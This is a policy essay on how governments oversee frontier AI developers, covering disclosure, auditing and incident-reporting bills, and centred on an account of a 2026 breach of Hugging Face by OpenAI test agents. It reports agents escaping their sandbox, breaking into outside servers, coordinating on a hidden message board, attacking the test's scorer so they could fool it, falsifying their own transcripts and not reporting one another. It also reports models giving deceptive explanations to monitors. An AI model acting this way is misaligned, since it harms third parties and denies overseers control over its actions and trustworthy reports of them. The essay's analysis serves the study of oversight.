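# Government oversight of large AI companies: partnership, regulation and corporate secrecy

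## What AI companies keep secret and how a government can find out

Government oversight of AI companies covers how public authorities learn what the developers of the most capable AI systems are building, test those systems and, in some cases, restrict them. These systems are called frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes models whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. Only a few companies, among them Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, train such models. These companies know far more about their systems than the governments meant to oversee them, and most of what governments know is what the companies choose to tell them. This imbalance is called information asymmetry.

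AI developers can disclose information publicly or confidentially. They usually disclose it publicly in a system card, a document published at a model's release in which the developer reports its own tests of the model. Confidential disclosures go only to a government body or another trusted recipient.

### What the companies hold back

The weights are the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. Anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) contrasted OpenAI and Anthropic, whose customers could reach the models only through an online interface, with Meta and the research group EleutherAI, which had released weights publicly.

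Companies also keep secret much of what went into training their models. The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, which the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026) presented in March, would require them to disclose where their training data came from, how they trained the model and whether they collect data from users. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026), it would apply to the makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

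AI companies also rarely share full safety test results outside the company. OpenAI once attested to METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes such yes-or-no assurances as the minimal level of disclosure. A full report would have included methods, thresholds and transcripts.

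Internal deployment, a company's use of a model for its own work before or without public release, is even harder to see from outside. Anthropic used an early version of Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyberattack abilities, internally from 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) gives these dates and puts the comparable period for OpenAI's GPT-4 at roughly six months.

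AI companies can also keep security weaknesses and incidents secret. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. He could do this only because Anthropic gave him access. At OpenAI, an internal research model broke through its network isolation, and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026. Those dates come from OpenAI's statement of 18 November, as reported in unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026).

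### Good and bad reasons for secrecy

Some of this secrecy protects the public. A thief with a copy of the weights could train the safeguards out of the model and use it beyond the developer's control. Publishing test results can also be dangerous, since the transcript of a biology evaluation may name particular pathogens and a report on a safety filter may describe how to get past it. Delaney and colleagues likewise argue that publishing the details of defences against disloyal staff would help a malicious insider get around them.

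Other reasons for secrecy protect the company itself. Figures on how it divides its computing power could alert competitors to a new training run well before release. Admitting that its models work for long stretches without human review could damage its reputation. A written finding that a model is dangerous also becomes evidence of what the company knew if somebody later sues. In *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023) note that tobacco companies concealed evidence of harm for about fifty years, and they expect AI developers to face similar incentives.

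The danger of theft or misuse is a reason not to publish information, but a much weaker reason not to share it with an authority that can keep it secret. The same goes for the need to protect commercial plans. Kolt and colleagues base their reporting scheme roughly on this distinction. Developers give details of training runs and planned applications to government alone, but also share information about risks, incidents and safeguards with independent experts and other participating developers. The scheme requires the government body that receives the information to have the security to protect it, the competence to understand it, the authority and resources to act on it, and enough independence to act impartially. If the body lacks that security, the fear of theft becomes a fair objection to confidential disclosure as well.

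Embarrassment is a poor reason to withhold information from a regulator. The one respectable argument for sparing companies public embarrassment is that a developer may look less hard for problems if it must publish whatever it finds. The larger, practical difficulty is that the same document often contains both details that would be dangerous to release and details that are merely embarrassing, and under voluntary arrangements the company usually decides what to redact.

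### Models that no outsider knows about

Outsiders can learn about a released model even if its maker does not cooperate, because users complain about it, researchers probe it, journalists write about it and competitors study it. None of this happens with a model used only inside the company. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains why this is a problem for regulators. An agency ordinarily establishes that an activity falls within its jurisdiction, then demands documents, judges compliance and enforces the rules. With an internal model, the agency cannot complete the first step. To establish jurisdiction it needs facts such as the model's capabilities and the computing power used in training, but it cannot demand them until it has jurisdiction.

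The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill of September 2025, would let the Department of Energy obtain code, training data and weights on request. That is about as much access as a law can grant, but officials would have to know what to request and from whom. The bill's ban on non-compliant deployment also covers only systems that leave the developer's custody. A company could run a powerful internal system for years without detection unless an employee spoke up.

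This argument applies more strongly to models than to companies. Few firms can train a frontier model and their names are known, so an agency with the legal power could write to all of them. But it could not ask about a particular model it had never heard of, or tell whether a company had left one out of its reply. Internal deployment also does not always have a clear starting date. Engineers may retrain a model on the company's own code, connect it to other systems and gradually widen its permissions, so the system in use in March may be rather different from the one assessed in January.

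Internal versions can also be more dangerous than released ones. Staff may work with "helpful-only" models, which lack the usual training to refuse harmful requests, and may allow a model to change code or launch training runs. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios on 24 November 2026, reported that staff at both companies worried about the dangers of models not yet released. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* relays reports that the most advanced internal systems gave deceptive explanations to satisfy human monitors, and that insiders were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

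The account relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources, so it gives reason to investigate but doesn't establish the facts. Still, an internal-only policy would prevent the public release that most outside review depends on. The first reactions from Congress were to a news story. Representative Greg Casar said that Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

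### Proposals for reporting on internal deployment

One solution is a standing duty to report, so that the regulator doesn't have to know what to ask for. California and New York already require periodic summaries of the risks from internal use, but largely let the companies decide what to include. Delaney and colleagues propose a fuller standard, under which a developer would write a risk report whenever it began using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and would argue why that use is safe. The report would cover two threats, a model that misbehaves without human direction and an insider who misuses a model, and would examine the means, motive and opportunity for each.

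For a misbehaving model, evidence of means includes its scores on research and engineering tests. Evidence of motive includes how it behaves in "honeypot" tests, where testers plant a tempting chance to misbehave. Opportunity depends on the model's permissions and on how closely the company monitors it. The public could read a summary, but the part on insiders would go to regulators in a confidential annex.

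Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, ask for information on capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance, every 90 days or sooner if internal use changes significantly. They would put four disclosures first:

- which worrying model behaviours the company monitors, and what it plans to do on seeing them
- how far internal models differ in capability from public ones in the areas that matter
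- what safeguards apply to internal models
- what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and by what method

The last item is probably the most informative, since a falling share would be an early sign that people were losing track of how the next model gets made. Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders would struggle to verify any of these reports, but they think companies have little incentive to mislead because regulators can later use their published statements against them. This seems optimistic, because a false statement is risky only if somebody eventually gains enough access to expose it.

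*Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, October 2026) reports on a framework from the Washington advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, under which firms would disclose how they use AI to develop new models.

### Grades of access

Verification requires access, and there are three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, a tester can only ask the model questions and read its output. Grey-box access also lets the tester see some of the model's internal workings, and white-box access lets the tester see all of them. Company records and staff are another source of information.

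| What the outsider can use | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The finished, public model | Behaviour that ordinary users encounter | Abilities that safeguards mask; any danger before release |
| An unreleased model with safeguards off and its written reasoning visible (black-box) | Dangerous abilities; whether a poor result is a refusal or a real limit | Rare behaviour and hidden triggers that no test question happens to hit |
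| The probabilities behind each output, plus further training on the tester's own data (grey-box) | How likely a rare output is; dormant abilities that retraining brings out | Flaws that only a full view of the internals would expose |
| Weights and all internal calculations (white-box) | Hidden abilities and internal signs of deception | How the company uses the model, and who may use it |
| Internal records, logs and staff | Unannounced models, incidents, security practice, unpublished tests | Dangers that the company itself has not found |

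A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text and then picks one. Suppose a dangerous answer appears once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who asks 1,000 times and sees only the answers will miss it about nine times in ten, while one who can also read the probabilities can estimate directly how likely the dangerous answer is.

Deeper access carries security risks. Charnock and colleagues note that probabilities can help a tester work out a model's size and design, and that white-box access might in the worst case help someone reconstruct the weights. Developers can reduce the risk by letting evaluators work on site, or through a controlled interface that keeps the weights on the company's servers. Evaluators also need enough time. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. Yet the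 UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, and the private evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Auditors check a company's practices and claims against a standard, while external evaluators test its models. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see governance records and how computing power is allocated, and to interview employees, because harm can arise from how a company runs a model as well as from the model itself. A government that wants to know whether an unannounced model exists may learn more from records of how the company uses its computing power than from the weights of every model it has already announced.

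### Six requirements and four questions

Much of this thinking comes from a 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues, which set out six requirements for external scrutiny under the acronym ASPIRE. Scrutineers need *access* to models and to information about them. They need a *searching attitude*, because a developer can prepare for a fixed test, much as Volkswagen designed cars that met emissions limits only while regulators were testing them. Scrutiny should be in *proportion* to the risk, and heaviest for the most capable and novel systems. *Independence* means that the developer gives up some control over who the scrutineers are, who pays them, what they examine and how, what access they get, and what happens to their results. *Resources* include money, computing power and time, and the paper recommended at least six months of scrutiny before release. *Expertise* has to span many fields,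 and in some of them, such as biological weapons, governments employ a good share of the few experts.

Enron's auditors failed to report fraud at the company. Anderljung and colleagues blame formulaic standards and a lack of independence, among other causes, and fear that bad scrutiny of AI could also create a false sense of security.

The ASPIRE account of independence, with legal force added, gives four questions to ask about any oversight arrangement: who sees the information, whether they can compel its disclosure, what reaches the public, and what the overseers can do with what they find.

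METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR their most capable internal models, the models' raw written reasoning and a wide range of non-public information. METR judged that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it very hard to shut down.

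METR saw a great deal but had no power to compel the companies. Any company could withdraw without public notice before approving the use of its information. Companies could remove non-public details about themselves from the public report, but they had no right to veto it. METR had no power to act on its findings beyond publishing them.

### Partnership and regulatory control

In a partnership, a company shows a government what it has agreed to show, and it may stop sharing. Officials who dislike what they see can advise the company, object or leave the partnership. Under regulation, the law sets what the company must show and penalizes refusal, and the regulator can order changes or block a release.

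A government can move gradually from voluntary cooperation to compulsion. In May 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* urged the administration to award federal contracts only to developers that had completed a pre-deployment evaluation (outside testing before release) and received approval. A company could still refuse the evaluation and lose the government's business. The letter also proposed compulsory reports on cyber and weapons risks under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence.

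Partnership can give overseers deeper access than legal control does. The state laws require summaries of internal risk, whereas METR, which has no legal power, tested the internal models of four companies with their consent. But METR acknowledges that, because its work depends on good relations with the companies, it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. A statutory regulator would depend less on the companies' goodwill, though regulatory capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the industry it oversees, can compromise it too.

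## What came out after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps using software tools. OpenAI, Hugging Face and outside investigators have published accounts of the breach, so outsiders can trace who knew what and when, which is rare for an accident inside a frontier developer.

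### Two months of warnings

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified flaw and bring back a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. Some of the tasks are probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had not been solved by any of the company's models. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access, and it ran them without the safeguards that it puts on its public products. Most of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

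The problems had begun by 12 May, when an agent left a note for other agents on a shared internal service. On 26 May an agent reached the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed both kinds of behaviour in late May. On 4 July heavy agent activity knocked out the shared service, but the leaders who handled the incident did not know that the agents had built themselves a message board. Security staff closed one known weakness and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the agents' messages. OpenAI approved a restart of the tests on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had a new message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

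Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. They ran commands on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data before the company shut them out. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the intrusion from start to finish. The company also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know which model was behind them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

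OpenAI did not know at first who had broken into Hugging Face either. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that on 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Meanwhile, OpenAI's agents were moving deeper into its internal network. A security alert on 19 July led staff to the agents, and on 20 July OpenAI found evidence that they had probably carried out the Hugging Face attack. It told Hugging Face and the public by 21 July.

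OpenAI had a system for monitoring its models' written reasoning but had not switched it on for these tests. It now says that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That claim may be too favorable, because OpenAI improved its monitors with the hindsight of the investigation. A duty to report could not have produced a warning on 11 July, because the company knew of nothing to report. It could only have helped earlier, by making somebody at OpenAI explain what the team had seen in May.

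### An investigation by invitation

OpenAI gave its first detailed account of the break-in at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August and published a 37-page technical report on 26 August. OpenAI had also invited in METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, and the two published a 91-page joint report the same day as OpenAI's.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe the arrangement in detail. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, worked under contract to METR. The three of them spent six days on OpenAI's premises. Under an agreement of 29 July they would answer seven questions about the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July, including one that OpenAI had asked them to add, on whether the design of the test had contributed.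 The agreement left out:

- what the agents had done in May, and their attack on OpenAI's own network after 13 July
- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and how far the intruders had got
- how training had produced the behaviour, and whether it was part of a wider pattern
- how OpenAI had investigated the breach, and what it planned to change

The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems and had to ask the company for data. They began with about 80 transcripts, each a step-by-step record of one agent's actions and "thoughts", and received about 200 more before the end of their first visit. On a second visit, they traced a sample of the agents' messages and found that most of the agents that wrote them were missing from the files. OpenAI repeated the check and estimated that the files covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then invited the investigators back a third time and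 gave them more transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300 and covering a little over 90% of the activity on the message board. The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

OpenAI deserves credit for the third visit, because it could have accepted the investigators' offer to publish on the smaller set of records as long as they could state its limits. But the episode shows how much a voluntary investigation depends on which records the company selects first. OpenAI had searched for signs of intrusion and missed most of the participants, though nobody has accused it of choosing the early files to mislead.

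METR took no fee, as is its usual policy, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. The investigators needed the models because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), far more than three people could read. They gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which made errors that sometimes took them a while to catch. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators say they cannot rule out that it misled them.

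OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general description of its scope and terms. It allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in the private version, and withheld some details of how it had trained and used the internal model. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI made no unmarked cuts that mattered to their conclusions. They mention no right for OpenAI to delay publication, though its reviews took some time. The investigators submitted a first draft on 1 August and received the last redactions on 24 August, two days before both reports came out. They did not see OpenAI's report beforehand or check its claims.

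### What the investigators found

OpenAI had already disclosed the message board. The investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents had used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. Some agents took charge and assigned work to the rest.

They also found that most of the agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how the test's scoring program worked so that they could fool it, and not to steal the answers, as was usually thought. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it, though OpenAI's version made no such check. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour found that about 60 mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, while about 30 were mainly looking for solutions or other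 agents' transcripts. OpenAI's own summary lists the search for solutions online as a main cause of the attack.

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained entries that an agent had falsified, so that the log showed one command while the agent ran another. The cases found were small and obvious experiments, aimed at the scorer rather than at people. Still, this is the most troubling finding for anyone who investigates such incidents, because transcripts are the first thing an outside investigator would ask for. The investigators learned of the successful falsifications only on their third visit, after an automated search for deception had missed them.

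No agent reported the others to a human either, according to a search of all the transcripts, though between three and six considered it. A few declined to join the attack.

Some facts remain private even after both reports. Forlini points out that OpenAI did not publish the exact instructions it gave the agents, and that its report omits the kind of code and system evidence Hugging Face included. Wijk and colleagues only summarize the instructions, in which OpenAI told each agent to use the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail.

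### The Medicare access

OpenAI was much slower to report another intrusion. On 18 June 2026 its AI gained access to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion. An Australian parliamentary hearing followed on 6 October.

OpenAI didn't know about the access for at least 44 of those days, and only better monitoring could have shortened that period. It then took another 10 to 40 days to tell the government, depending on when in August it discovered the access. It had taken about a day after tracing the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. One likely reason for the difference is that Hugging Face had already announced its breach and called in law enforcement, so some account of the attack was going to become public anyway. OpenAI may also have needed longer to establish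 what had happened in Australia. Two cases are too few to be sure, but they give some reason to doubt that a company will be as prompt when nobody else is investigating.

### Inquiries that can demand documents

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Subcommittee on Disaster Management, opened an investigation on 9 September with a six-page letter to OpenAI's chief executive. CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* reports that he asked 16 questions and requested records of the company's policies and its handling of rogue AI activity, with answers and records due by 1 October.

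Hawley's main charge is that OpenAI knew its agents were misbehaving and let the tests continue. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) notes that the METR investigation did not establish when the company became aware, because that was outside its scope. OpenAI's own account partly supports him, since somebody at the company knew in late May and OpenAI restarted the tests in July. It is still unclear whether the people who approved the restart had been told, and the only evidence so far that they had not is OpenAI's word.

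He also complained that the outside investigators could not query the internal model behind the attack. OpenAI had told them it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This is a sensible precaution with a dangerous model, but it prevents anyone from rerunning the events to test an explanation.

A letter from a senator is only a request, but Senate rules let committees and subcommittees subpoena documents and testimony, though a chairman usually needs the minority's consent or a vote. The Senate can ask a court to enforce these subpoenas. Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI first responded publicly by pointing to the investigation and report it had already completed. It also reports that Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal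 cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information they could use to assess its models.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, has stronger routine powers. It can order companies to file written reports, issue civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas, and go to federal court if a company refuses. On 30 September an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. Little else about the inquiry is public, because the FTC normally keeps its investigations confidential. But its job is to pursue unfair or deceptive business practices, so it could more easily investigate whether OpenAI misled anyone about its safeguards than why the agents behaved as they did.

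### The case for a standing accident investigator

METR had set out what a thorough investigation would need before it entered OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff and automated searches of the training data. For a deeper study, METR would also want to retrain models without parts of the data to see which parts had caused the behaviour. At OpenAI, its investigators had the interviews and, eventually, nearly complete transcripts of the attack, but no access to the internal model or its training data.

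An official investigator with the power to obtain records could have pursued the questions that the agreement excluded, starting with the May warnings and the July restart. The investigator could also have compared companies. Wijk and colleagues mention that other developers' agents have improvised message boards too, but they had agreed not to address whether the July breach was part of a wider pattern.

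The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents, is the familiar model for independent investigations. One reader commenting on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* asked for NTSB-level access and editorial independence, required by law if companies would not grant them.

The main objection to compulsion is that it makes people less candid. Engineers who expect their words to turn up in a lawsuit will write less down and bring a lawyer to the interview. The objection has some merit, because a subpoena can produce documents but can't easily produce the kind of help OpenAI gave. Its researchers answered questions at short notice during a busy period, and the company raised technical limits so that the investigators could work faster.

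Relying on companies' goodwill also affects how candid investigators are. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced how they drafted and redacted it. They stand by their conclusions. An investigator that needed no invitation would have less reason to weigh that risk.

The NTSB deals with the problem by separating the search for causes from the assignment of blame. It can subpoena records but cannot fine anyone, and federal law bars the use of its accident reports in lawsuits for damages, though victims can still sue using evidence they gather elsewhere. The same separation would suit AI accidents, and it meets most of the objection, which is about how others might later use what people say. The work would still be expensive. Six days of analysis took $400,000 worth of computing, on a model that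 OpenAI supplied with its cyber safeguards off. A public body would need a comparable budget and a way to analyse the evidence without depending on the company under investigation.

### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 25 June, about two weeks before the attack. The bill would direct the Secretary of Commerce to decide which models and developers pose significant risks to national security or public safety. Those developers would have to report certain events within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that they had occurred, and sooner if serious harm was imminent or under way.

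The bill would require developers to report events such as a model trying to evade human control or gain unauthorised access to other systems, the theft of model weights, and the discovery that a model could give serious help with cyberattacks or with weapons such as biological ones. They would also have to report a model's ability to speed up AI research unprompted, if they believed it had serious security implications. The bill covers near misses too, in which only luck or someone outside the company prevented harm.

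The Secretary could subpoena records and testimony to check compliance and impose penalties of up to $2 million, with each day of a continuing violation counting as a separate violation. In return, developers would get much of the protection sought in the candour objection. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, and governments could not use its contents to regulate or penalise the developer, except to enforce the reporting duty. Governments could still act on the information to prevent harm, and the developer would remain liable for anything others could prove without relying on the report.

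If the bill had been law in May, one team's observation that agents were reaching the internet might have triggered a report by early June, about five weeks before the attack. But OpenAI could have argued that the company did not "know" what one team had noticed. The bill also exempts behaviour that appears solely because an evaluation was designed to bring it out, if the model is not in production use and the behaviour does not suggest that it would act the same way there. This exemption probably would not have covered the July attack, since agents in ExploitGym are supposed to attack practice programs, not other companies. It also does not seem to cover the first warning in May, which arose in training. But a company unsure whether to report could use the exemption to justify staying silent.

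Under the bill, reports would go to the Commerce Department, which would inform congressional leaders and the chairs of selected committees, within 48 hours in the most urgent cases. The Secretary could demand records to enforce the reporting duty, but the bill does not require anyone to establish why an incident happened or to publish the answer, so it would not create an AI equivalent of the National Transportation Safety Board. The bill exempts the reports from freedom of information requests. It also gives the victim of an attack no right to be told about it, so it would not have required OpenAI to tell Hugging Face or the Australian government.

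The bill had one sponsor and no amendments when LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) recorded its referral to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In late August, PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act* still listed the bill's status as introduced. AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026) covers a separate Senate bill on tracking AI incidents, which dates from 21 July, the day OpenAI admitted its part in the breach. OpenAI has since asked Congress for mandatory national rules that include incident reporting and independent assessments, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*.

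## Voluntary pledges: the 2023 White House commitments and the 2026 Accord

While bills on AI incidents are pending in Congress, the White House has relied on promises from AI companies. The Biden administration collected one set in July 2023, and the Trump administration collected another on 29 September 2026. No law requires the companies to keep either set.

### What the companies promised in 2023

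Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were the first to sign the 2023 White House commitments. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, joined in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments, three of which would give outsiders information about models.

The companies promised that their own staff and outside experts would "red-team" major new models, which means attacking a model to find out what harm it could do. They would test whether a model could help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons, hack computer systems, copy itself, or cause societal harms such as bias. They promised to "work toward" sharing information with governments and one another about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. They also promised to publish a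 report on each significant new release, covering its safety evaluations, main limitations and adversarial test results. They could leave out findings on dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible.

The wording left large gaps. Promises about particular models covered only those more powerful overall than any then on the market, such as GPT-4, so a company whose new model only matched GPT-4 had not promised to report on it. For the September signatories, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own best model. The testing and reporting promises also covered only public releases, not models used solely inside a company, and set no deadline for publishing a report. Fortune (2023) noted that the pledges called for some outside oversight without naming anyone to audit the companies or hold them accountable.

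The White House called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding rules. The companies meant them to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues.

### How well they kept the promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 signatories on the eight commitments. They broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the original wording, such as whether a company reports its safety evaluations. They looked for evidence only in what each company had published by 31 December 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports. Two of the researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

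The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple came last with 13%.

The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. The study gives the average as 17% in its summary and 23% in its results. The whole difference comes from Palantir, a data analysis company that is listed as scoring zero but has 100% in the table of scores. The next lowest averages were 34% for rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses and 35% for red-teaming. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had tested for every kind of risk named in the red-teaming commitment.

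Only the same two companies had demonstrably shared non-public information with the government. Both had signed agreements with CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which was then called the US AI Safety Institute. The others had joined the institute's consortium, but the researchers found no evidence that companies gave the government anything confidential through it.

All 16 companies published information about what their models could do, which also serves as advertising, but only five published safety evaluations. This contrast suggests that companies reliably kept the promises that served their commercial interests anyway.

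A zero in the study means the researchers found no public proof, so a company may have kept a promise without saying so. This matters most for the security of model weights, because a full public description of the safeguards would help thieves. Apart from the reporting commitment, the companies had not promised to publish evidence of compliance. Some high scores, however, are too generous. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated audio and images, but half of them passed automatically because they made no models that produce either.

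Even a high score doesn't prove the pledge changed anything, because companies might have done much of this work without the White House, as FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* pointed out. After the 2024 election, FedScoop asked all 16 signatories whether they would stick to the commitments, and only some said they would. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

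### Late and missing safety reports

In spring 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published any safety test results, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. Google had labelled the first release of Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental, and OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* acknowledges the argument that the commitments never required a company to publish its report on the day of release. Google probably kept its promise as worded. OpenAI also has a reasonable defence, since the reporting promise covered only models that advanced the frontier. But for weeks nobody outside Google could tell whether it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for dangerous abilities, which the reports were supposed to reveal. Both episodes came after the period that Wang and colleagues studied, and involved two of the three companies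 that scored highest in their study.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic had made a stronger promise than any the White House obtained. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, it pledged to pause training more powerful models if it could not put matching safeguards in place. Anthropic removed the pledge in February 2026.

Anthropic needed nobody's permission to withdraw its promise to pause, because it had written the policy and could amend it at any time. It would also have judged for itself whether its safeguards were adequate. Any official who had relied on the promise as a safeguard lost it without a hearing or a vote. Withdrawing a promise openly is better than leaving it in place and ignoring it. But a promise to pause is most valuable when pausing would let competitors get ahead, which is also when a company has the strongest reason to rewrite it.

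Companies can pause without having promised to. OpenAI did so in September 2026, but it also decided for itself when to resume.

### The four layers of the Accord

Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ten weeks after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed the 2023 commitments, are not on the list. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

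The 2026 Accord is two pages long. Its main provisions, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), call for each company training and deploying frontier models to set up four "layers of controls and audits".

The bottom layer is technical. Companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether the models behave as their developers intend) in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They are also to make sure that models do not hack into systems or enter them in unintended ways. The Accord's clearest improvement is that these controls apply during training as well as deployment, so they should reach the unreleased models that the 2023 testing and reporting promises missed.

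An internal team checks whether the controls work and makes sure someone fixes any problems. Such a team might have noticed that OpenAI's monitoring was switched off during the tests that led to the breach. But it would still report to the same management as the engineers it was checking.

The third layer is an independent external "auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the controls and monitoring are "operating as intended". Because the company sets the intention, it could pass the audit with a weak safeguard that works as designed.

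At the top, an independent committee of the board receives reports from internal teams and the outside auditor, and makes sure the company deals with what they find. Directors who have received a written warning can't easily claim later that they knew nothing. But their independence depends on who controls the company. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of shareholder votes at Meta, so he can replace directors who displease him.

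### What the Accord leaves out

Business Standard notes that the Accord does not set a single testing method or provide for a common auditor appointed by the government. The signatory companies are to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices. Until they agree on standards, six auditors could use six different tests, and the results might not be comparable.

The government also has no part in choosing the auditors or evaluators. Each company hires its own, and their reports go to the board committee. None of the four layers requires a company to send a report to the government or publish one, so the public could learn that an audit had taken place without learning what the auditor found. A later section covers how evaluators work and who pays them.

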